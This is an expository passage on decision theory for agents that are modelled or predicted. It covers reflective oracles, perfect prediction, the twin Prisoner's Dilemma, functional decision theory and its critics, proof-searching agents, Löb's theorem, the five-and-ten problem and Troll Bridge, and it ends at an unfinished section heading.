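*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a way to handle the abrupt response. The oracle is an idealised device that a program can query while it runs. Each query specifies a program M and a number p. M can use the same oracle, and can even be the program making the query. The oracle outputs 1 if the probability that M returns 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its output at random.

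A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always return 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below one half, the program would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability can be exactly one half if the oracle answers 1 half the time.

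If 1 stands for one box, this program is the abrupt agent, except that it can't detect when the forecast is exactly at its threshold. The oracle's freedom lets the response g take any value from 0 to 1 at r = 0.5, which fills the gap where g jumps. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. The proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers responses that are ranges of values instead of single numbers.

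An agent can also use the oracle to choose. Suppose it has two acts, 0 and 1, whose utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that computes the outcome of each act and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Overall, E is more likely to return 1 than 0 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle which output is more likely and takes the matching act.

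This construction largely includes the agent's reasoning in its own model. The agent is a program in the world it reasons about, alongside other agents that may be reasoning about it. Fallenstein and colleagues also require the agent's suppositions about its acts to have the consistency property.

The main application of reflective oracles is to games such as Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Deterministic players that could predict each other perfectly would have no consistent pair of choices. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Agents of this design always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads to it.

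The oracle guarantees at least one solution, but there may be several. For example, a program that returns the oracle's prediction of its own output could return 1 always, never or half the time. A modeller has to specify the oracle for each supposition to have a single outcome.

These agents also follow CDT. When one of them considers a different act, it changes its own output but holds the oracle's answers fixed. If Newcomb's predictor had consulted the oracle, the agent would therefore hold the prediction fixed too, and would take both boxes.

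The oracle is an idealisation, but programs can approach it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer for such a strategy, although there may be no way to tell when it has. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are in.

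### A forecast that would have been right either way

By contrast, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) assumes that the forecast was right and would also have been right if the agent had chosen otherwise. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) requires that, for every option, the predictor would have predicted it if the agent had chosen it. If the agent had chosen differently, the past would therefore have been different, although the choice wouldn't have caused the difference. Two-boxers assume that the past would have been the same. Fourny regards both positions as rational and attributes the dispute to different assumptions about free choice.

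His example for games is a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf of bread or keep it. If he keeps it, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1. If she takes it without paying, she gets 2 and he gets −1. In standard game theory, Peter reasons backwards from the end. Mary would gain by not paying, so he keeps the bread.

Fourny and colleagues look instead for an outcome that could still happen if everyone knew about it in advance. If Peter had foreseen that Mary wouldn't pay, he would have kept the bread, so they rule out the outcome in which he hands it over and she doesn't pay. They compare that outcome to a time traveller killing his own grandfather. Peter now chooses between a payoff of 0 for keeping the bread and 1 for handing it over, so he hands it over, and Mary pays.

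They prove that eliminating outcomes in this way always leaves exactly one, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The proof covers finite games without chance moves in which two players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. It also assumes that both players reason this way and know that they do. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) notes that in normal-form games, where each player picks a whole strategy at once, the corresponding solution is also unique if it exists, but that some games have none.

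Mary with the bread in her hands is in the same position as an agent looking at the million. She could apparently walk away without paying. Fourny replies that Peter would have foreseen this, so she would never have had the bread. The supposition "Mary has the bread and doesn't pay" therefore has no outcome. If Peter foresaw it and gave her the bread anyway, he acted against his own interests, which the theory excludes. If he kept the bread, she never had the chance to refuse payment. Fourny's method treats the lack of an outcome as a reason not to choose the option, while other methods treat it as a defect in the model. Fourny suggests that readers who find this too strong can think of Mary as following a moral principle like those Kant proposed.

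Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee the million in the original transparent-box problem either. Suppose the predictor is a player who prefers being right to being wrong. The elimination removes both outcomes in which it is wrong. Two outcomes remain. Either the box is full and the agent takes only that box, or it is empty and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor then brings about whichever it prefers. If it would rather keep its money, it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

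Intervening on Mary's rule also leads to an exchange, and both rules she compares have an outcome. Suppose Peter can read her rule. If the rule is to pay for any bread she receives, he hands over the loaf and she gets 1. If the rule is not to pay, he keeps the loaf and she gets 0. Before Peter decides, Mary has a clear reason to prefer the rule of paying. Once she has the bread, the comparison favours paying only if she ignores the fact that Peter has already handed over the loaf.

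## An identical twin: changing the output of a shared algorithm

Newcomb's predictor has to examine an agent to foresee its choice, but an exact copy of the agent makes the same choice without examining it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that play once and can't communicate. Each program knows that the other is identical and cares only about its own payoff. The table shows the payoffs for one of them.

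| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The programs run the same code on the same input, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's act in place of the prediction.

### Changing one twin

Let A be the agent's act and B the twin's, where each is C (cooperate) or D (defect). Neither act causes the other, so intervening on A leaves B alone. If the twin cooperates with probability p, the expected payoffs are

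do(A = C): 2p

do(A = D): 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 for any p, so CDT defects.

When a predictor read the agent's rule, CDT's answer changed once the agent intervened on its rule instead of its act. That isn't enough against a twin. Suppose each machine compiles its decision rule from the same source code, S. There is nothing to observe, so we can write each rule as the act it prescribes:

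F₁ = S and F₂ = S

A = F₁ and B = F₂

If the code prescribes cooperation, abduction gives S = C. The intervention do(F₁ = D) replaces the first equation, so the agent's machine now has the rule D, while the twin's machine still compiles C from S. The agent gets 3. If it doesn't know what its code prescribes, the expected payoffs are again 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. This is why, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a version of CDT that chooses among rules takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin.

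The altered equations are consistent. They describe a possible situation in which one machine's program has been changed, but the two machines are then no longer identical. An agent that chooses by these sums defects, and so does its twin, so the agent never collects the 3 points.

Intervening on S would change both machines and give 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But this works only if the programs have a common source. If two programmers had written the same code independently, there would be no shared file to alter, even though the programs would match just as reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe who discover arithmetic without any contact and build calculators that agree on every sum.

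### A node for the result of a calculation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that ordinary causal graphs leave something out even when there is a common cause. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but hasn't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and the observer thinks each is equally likely.

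The calculators came from the same factory, which is why they are alike. But once the observer knows the complete state of both, the factory provides no further information, so an ordinary causal graph treats the two displays as independent. It gives a 25% probability that Mongolia will show 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Now someone offers the observer a $2 ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. Exactly one of these will happen, so the ticket is certain to make 10 cents. According to the graph, it has only a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58.

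Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. This logical node stands for the output of a calculation, not a physical event. He uses the arrows to show that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, without claiming that numbers act on circuits.

Yudkowsky then has the agent represent its own decision as the result of a calculation. In his example, Andy is a human mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. someone copies Andy, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box according to the copy's choice. Andy chooses at 8. An observer who knows Andy's state at 7 but can't simulate him still expects the two choices to match, so the observer's graph needs a logical node. A causal decision theorist who relies on this match when predicting other players but ignores it when making his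 own choice makes the same exception Carl did. He imagines that one calculation has two different results, and Yudkowsky holds that an agent should never use a model it can see is logically inconsistent.

Soares and Fallenstein draw the corresponding graph for the twins. If R is the result of the algorithm that both programs run, then A = R and B = R. Setting R to C gives the agent 2, and setting it to D gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

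This model passes the first two tests because each supposition has one outcome, and supposing the actual result returns the actual payoff. It also comes closer to including the agent's reasoning, because R is the output of that reasoning, although the graph doesn't show the steps. An agent that compares 2 with 1 can consistently hold the model only if it cooperates.

The calculator example supports only part of this. It shows that someone who hasn't finished a calculation should use one display to infer the other. The twin, however, has to set the node's value and see what changes. It may have to do this even when it already knows the value and has no uncertainty left for the node to represent.

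### From timeless to functional decision theory

According to Soares and Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai independently discovered that an agent should consider changes to the output of its algorithm instead of the behaviour of its hardware. Dai published updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky called his version timeless decision theory. Dai's agent also keeps its original probabilities after an observation, so it can take one box even when it sees the million. MacDermott and colleagues think that Dai meant his theory to be evidential but prefer to read it as intervening on a logical node. They add that comparing it with later theories is hard because nobody has formally defined them.

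Yudkowsky and Soares named functional decision theory in 2017. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented it to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

FDT depends on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and both would show something else if the sum were different. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence, so if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in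 Tokyo.

FDT applies Pearl's do-operator to a graph G that contains these dependencies. If P is the agent's probability distribution and o its observation, the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[W | do(FDT(P, G, o) = a)]

The expression FDT(P, G, o) names the node that represents what the theory itself recommends given these inputs. The graph G therefore contains a node whose name refers to G. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless because the agent can name the result before knowing it.

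### Supposing the impossible

The FDT agent supposes something that is impossible by itself, whereas in Ahmed's bets only the combination of the supposed past, laws and act was impossible. If a function returns C for some input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is always 7,336. "If this function had returned D, the twin would have defected" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

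In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that the twin would defect if the function returned D and that the twin would cooperate. Yet some counterpossibles seem true and others false. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that the encryption protecting the internet would fail if P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, were true. This would still seem right after someone had proved the conjecture false, but logic alone would give no reason to prefer this conditional to its opposite.

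Schwarz raises this difficulty as an objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million and that it held a round square. The philosopher William MacAskill adds, in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), that the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336 would have very different laws of nature and probably no atoms. An agent couldn't learn anything about the boxes by imagining such worlds.

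Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent only needs to know how certain things, such as a predictor's forecast, would change if its own algorithm had a different output, and that people seem able to think about this. The agent doesn't have to evaluate counterpossibles in general. Their formula also only intervenes on the logical node of a graph that it takes as given, rather than deriving anything from a false statement. In the twin's graph, do(R = D) has one consequence for B and leads to no contradiction.

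This works only if the graph omits the facts that determine R. If we added nodes for the program's text and the rules for executing it, together they would entail R = C, and setting R to D would contradict them. Even without these nodes, R would fail independent fixability, the condition that prevented Ahmed's past, laws and act from appearing together in one model, because R = D is impossible. A defender could read "possible" more weakly, as "not yet ruled out by the agent's own calculations", but an agent that has finished calculating has ruled out R = D.

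Schwarz has a related worry that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent. An agent that supposes R = D presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails R = C. It is then certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. The graph is again a partial defence, because the probabilities of its remaining variables are coherent as long as arithmetic isn't among them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they require a graph because nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false logical statements.

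Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs for other problems stay fixed when the agent supposes a different output for this one. If they don't, FDT might recommend an act in this problem because a different act would be good in another. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, each input has its own node, so an agent can change one and leave the rest unchanged. Whether the others should stay fixed depends on the arrows between logical nodes, which the formula doesn't specify.

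### Drawing the graph

Even CDT needs someone to decide which part of the world counts as the agent's act, which is hard when the agent is a collection of transistors or runs on several machines. FDT also needs a way to identify algorithms in the physical processes that run them. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in a different language or deliberately obscured.

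Recognising exact copies wouldn't be enough. In another of their examples, the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs an arrow from R to the opponent's act and a second arrow from a source of randomness. The expected payoffs are

do(R = C): 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

do(R = D): 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperating is slightly better. If the opponent mirrors the agent with probability q, cooperating is better when 2q > 3 − 2q, which means q must exceed 75%.

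This opponent's program refers to the agent explicitly, so it is clear how changing R affects it. Suppose another opponent runs its own program, which never mentions the agent, but has made the same choice as the agent in 80% of past games. If R has an arrow to this opponent's act, the payoffs are again 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so the agent should cooperate. If there is no arrow, the payoffs are 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the agent should defect. The record of past games is the same in both cases. Soares and Fallenstein say that choosing between such graphs requires a better account of how changing one logical fact affects another, and they aren't sure a satisfactory general one exists.

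At least one restriction on the arrows is clear. None should run from a brain lesion to the output of the agent's decision function, because a lesion can't change what a given function returns for a given input. It can only affect which algorithm the brain runs or whether the body carries out the result. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case in which 20% of people have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot a despot but also makes them miss. Shooting and missing is worth −30, hitting is worth 10 and not shooting is worth 0. In one of their versions, the brain ignores FDT's advice with probability y, whether or not it has the lesion. Advising the agent to shoot is then worth (1 − y)(0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2 − 2y, so FDT advises shooting.

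The epistemic problem that MacDermott and colleagues raised about FDT is how an agent could learn the rest of the graph, since no experimenter can make the same function return something else. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that Pearl's account of learning causal graphs has no counterpart for logical graphs, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could probably manage without such a graph by conditioning on its rule instead of intervening on it. This updateless version of EDT needs only observed frequencies, and it cooperates with a twin. But if an agent is certain of its own rule, every other rule has probability zero, so conditioning on one again requires dividing by zero.

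### Predictors that run nothing

MacAskill argues that, without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory. Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the chooser's algorithm. For example, a predictor might only ask where the agent comes from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An agent following FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that defenders of FDT could accept this, but objects that the attraction of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

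Levinstein and Soares, whose paper MacAskill had read in draft, do accept it in one case. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent that knows this takes both boxes too. But they don't require the predictor to simulate anyone. In Death in Damascus, Death might look up the agent's location in an appointment book. If the agent considers the book reliable, they say, then the book's contents depend on the output of the agent's algorithm.

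They don't explain how the book differs from the eye-colour test. One difference is that an agent that knows it has blue eyes learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, whereas an agent that chooses Aleppo learns what is in the book. But EDT draws the same distinction without a logical graph.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change too abruptly. If a physical process, like the lesion, makes people take one box and also causes there to be money in it, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if we made the process more elaborate in tiny steps until it became a predictor, FDT's advice would have to switch to one box at some step. The case of the opponent that mirrors the agent provides a partial answer. FDT's advice there switches at 75%, but both acts are worth 1.5 at that point, so a small change makes little difference. The same would be true here if dependence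 on an algorithm came in degrees. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has a full one.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same thing as an ordinary calculator. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would likewise depend on how one reads the symbols.

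A graph can model the example with one node for the sum, an equation that copies it to the first display, and another that reverses the sign for the second. Someone who sees either display can then work out the other, whichever description of the foreign calculator is correct. This fits Yudkowsky's view that logical nodes are aids to prediction. But MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a complicated physical process runs very many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. An agent could ignore mappings that don't help it predict anything, but this would again define logical dependence in terms of prediction.

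### Advice that ignores what the agent knows

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to choose the right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected the agent to choose the right. FDT recommends the left box because, if the agent's algorithm had returned "left", the simulation would have too, and there would have been no bomb.

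MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain what each option will bring to take the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed a case against this principle, Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone is dying in the desert. A driver will take them to the city only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, they are certain what each option will bring, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires them to keep the money. But a person who follows the principle will almost certainly die in the desert, and many people think the rational choice is to pay.

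A similar defence applies to the bomb. An agent whose rule is to choose the left box burns once in 10²⁴ cases, while one that always chooses the right box pays $100 every time. Before the prediction, the first rule is better unless avoiding a death by burning is worth more than $10²⁶. This is a good reason to want the first rule in advance, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection about an agent that can already see the bomb.

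Schwarz reaches the same impasse with blackmail. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and paying won't affect what future blackmailers do. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who predictably refuse are less likely to be threatened this way. Schwarz calls refusing "insane", since the blackmailer has already made the threat, but admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. A reader of his post replied that a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten someone who would refuse, and a less reliable one would rarely do so, so people who refuse do better overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do in each problem, however the problem came about.

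Another of Schwarz's cases uses a shared algorithm directly. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they prefer a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers live worse lives than followers of CDT. The same reader answered that if every generation certainly follows FDT, the story needs an endless line of ancestors, each of whom had a child for the same reason. Schwarz replied that he hadn't assumed certainty, and that in his version he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

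He also describes a way to get twins to cooperate without a logical node. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, we can add the two payoffs. Cooperating then yields 4 if the other twin cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting yields 3 and 2 in the same cases. CDT recommends cooperating because it is better whatever the other twin does. But this changes what the agents want, and Soares and Fallenstein asked what a selfish agent should do.

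Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this problem, which may be false but is not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea, supposing a different decision function, because of what it implies about predictors. The twin case provides another reason to reject this kind of supposition. If the agent intervenes on what kind of agent it is, the physical model leaves the twin unchanged, and defecting is better by 1. If it conditions on being a cooperator, the twin cooperates too, but the agent is then reasoning as EDT does.

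## An agent that searches for proofs about itself

In the twin's graph, someone had to draw the arrows from the logical node R before the agent could use them. Soares and Fallenstein also tried a method that needs no graph. If the agent's environment is a program that includes the agent, the program's text determines what follows from each act, and the agent can search for a proof of it. Nobody has to identify the agent's copies beforehand, because a proof about the outcome has to take them into account.

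The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. Whenever a program halts, PA can prove what it returned by retracing the run step by step.

### From the best outcome down

The algorithm takes the text of the environment, the text of the agent, a list of acts and a list of possible outcomes. A again stands for the act and W for the outcome.

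1. Sort the outcomes from best to worst and start with the best.
2. For this outcome w, go through the acts in order. For each act a, check whether PA proves "A = a → W = w".
3. Return the first act for which it does.
4. If there is none, go to the next outcome and repeat. If the outcomes run out, return the first act on the list.

The arrow is the "if" of classical logic, so the statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. To suppose an act, the agent adds it as a premise and, unlike in Pearl's method, deletes no equation.

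In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search begins with 3. Cooperating leads to 2, because the twin also cooperates, and defecting leads to 1, because the twin also defects, so there should be no proof that either action leads to 3. The search then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns C.

The two claims that there is "no proof" need more support. If PA could prove that the agent cooperates, "A = D" would be provably false. Anything follows from a provably false premise, so PA would also prove that defecting leads to 3.

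### An agent that always returns Low

Soares and Fallenstein show the problem with an environment in which the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1. They use the search to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore proves "A = Med → W = 3". If the search checks Med before High, it names Med as the best act and 3 as its outcome, although Med leads to 2.

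If the agent checks High first, it gives the right answer by luck. PA proves that each act leads to 3, but also that each leads to 2 and to 1, so the method fails the test that every supposition should yield exactly one outcome. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks whether it makes sense to wonder what would happen if this program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

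### When the search evaluates itself

The result is better when the agent under evaluation is the search algorithm itself. Such an agent needs its own text as input, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. By this theorem, for any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation inserts a program's text into the search algorithm as the agent to be evaluated, that program is a search that evaluates itself.

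Now suppose PA proved that this agent doesn't take some act a. PA would then also prove that if the agent takes a, it gets the best outcome on the list. The search looks for that outcome first, so it would return either a or another act that PA links to the best outcome. Returning a would contradict the theorem that the agent doesn't take a. If the search returns another act, the agent takes it, so the "if" part of the theorem about that act is true and the agent gets the best outcome. A spurious proof therefore can't leave the agent with a worse outcome.

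This does not happen with the constant program, because that program never acts on the answer and so never makes the false premise true.

The argument provides the missing step for the twins. The best outcome, 3, is impossible when both programs act alike, so PA can't rule out either act. PA therefore can't prove that defecting leads to 3.

The model also includes more of the agent's reasoning than any earlier model, because the PA proofs are about the code of the search itself.

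Several assumptions are involved:

- The agent has a halting oracle, an idealised device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. A search for a proof that doesn't exist would otherwise run forever, and the agent would never get past the outcome 3. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best act, not to build something practical.
- PA is consistent. With the oracle, the argument needs slightly more than this, namely that PA proves nothing false about what the agent returns.
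- A proof exists that the best act leads to its outcome. There may be none if the environment is random, or if it contains other agents that are themselves searching for proofs about this one.

If we replace the oracle with a limit on proof length, the twin's program halts, so PA does prove that the twin cooperates, by a proof that retraces the whole search. PA also proves that defecting leads to 3. But both proofs are too long for the agent to find. The agent's suppositions make sense only because it chooses before it can prove what it will choose.

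### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Other proof-searching agents can reason their way to a bad action because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P means "PA proves P", so □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for statements P that it also proves outright, although one might expect it to prove this for every P.

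The proof uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → P ("if PA proves this sentence, then P"). Assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. If PA proves Ψ, it can check that proof, so it also proves □Ψ. Together these give P. So □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
3. But "□Ψ → P" is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has just proved Ψ.
4. PA therefore proves □Ψ, and by step 2 it proves P.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA is consistent. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

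In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. The agent in *Embedded Agency* looks for proofs that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds them it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proofs. But let P be the statement

(A = 5 → W = 5) and (A = 10 → W = 0)

If PA proves P, an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This shows that □P → P. The argument can be formalized in PA, since the agent's source code can be expressed there, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

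The proof is logically valid. P is true, and the agent never sees evidence against it because it never takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof spurious for this reason and notes that more thinking doesn't correct the error.

An agent that accepts any pair of proofs and checks short ones first takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that taking $10 leads to $10. But if someone rewrites the environment as a more complicated program that does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely grows. Being unsure of the situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% certain it faces this problem can apply the same argument to the case where it does.

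Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger of spurious proofs. Vladimir Slepnev gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where an agent receives a proof from outside. If the agent finds that the proof is valid and shows some act to be best, it takes that act. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid but spurious proof, which it will accept.

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by reading its opponent's program. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so a version of Löb's theorem for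 proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists. The proof outlined in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) constructs a sentence meaning "if this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate", which serves as Ψ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised programs of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

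DupocBot manages this without using any counterfactuals about itself, such as what would happen if it defected. It therefore can't get them wrong, but it also can't work out which act is best in a new problem.

### Playing chicken

The usual protection against spurious proofs is a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing its acts, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular one. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act at once.

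The agent should never have to act on the chicken rule, because taking an action that PA proves it doesn't take would make PA's theorem false. The rule works by guaranteeing that no such theorem exists. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that taking the $10 leads to $10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 leads to nothing, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule would make the agent take it. The Löbian argument breaks down earlier, at the step from "PA proves P" to "the agent takes the $5". That step now requires PA to prove that the chicken rule won't apply first, which it can't do without proving its own consistency.

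Searching from the best outcome down more or less includes the rule. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take an act, it also proves that taking the act implies the best outcome, so the agent takes it. An agent that searches this way therefore takes the $10.

*New report* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about agents that live in a predictable universe, search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. He showed that the rule of playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that these agents behave optimally. Roughly, suppose an agent wouldn't take act a even if it found a proof that it won't. Then a proof that it doesn't take a would make it true that it doesn't, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. This argument doesn't depend on how good the outcome of a is, so the agent refuses a even in an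 environment where a is by far the best act.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule makes possible a different Löbian argument, which Sam Eisenstat discovered and the post *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, defined here as crossing when PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and being blown up −10. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it can't prove any.

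Let P be "if the agent crosses, W = −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least 0. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing.
3. PA can also retrace the agent's run and prove that it crosses. It then proves that two different numbers are equal, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and W = −10.

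So if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the agent stays.

Not crossing the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. Its reasoning is harder to defend, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

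An agent that works with probabilities can also refuse to cross, even when the risk seems worth taking. The post considers one that gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. If crossing has probability zero, it crosses, following the chicken rule, and if staying has probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs given each act, as EDT does. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. By much the same argument as before, the agent becomes certain that crossing pays −10. It would still stay if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, although an agent that considered an explosion 99.99% likely would then expect to gain about 0.001 by crossing.

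One reader thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good and therefore that PA is consistent, which would mean that PA is inconsistent, so it had better stay. A reply in the comments compares the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. The player shouldn't reason that only a bad player would make the move, that a bad player would go on to blunder, and that the move therefore loses. They have to analyze the move to find out whether it is bad. If they assume from the start that it is, they may reject it only because it is a move they would reject.

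As in the cosmic-ray example, the agent treats its act as evidence of what caused it. Pearl's intervention avoids this problem with the troll, because do(cross) doesn't change the probability that PA is inconsistent, and the agent crosses if that probability is below one half. But an agent that evaluates its acts this way holds fixed every fact it doesn't cause, so it defects against its twin. The proof-based agent cooperates because it draws conclusions about other computations from its act, but its method doesn't distinguish the twin's choice, which should vary with the act, from the consistency of arithmetic, which should stay fixed.

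Weaker versions of the chicken rule include taking any act whose probability falls below a small threshold, or taking each act at random now and then. The troll can treat these as bad reasons too, and the same argument applies. A simple learning agent that never reasons about proofs can cross if it starts with enough optimism about crossing. Few people expect the troll case to arise in practice, and commenters on the post concede that it may be too hard. But dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are far more common.

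### Out-computing the predictor

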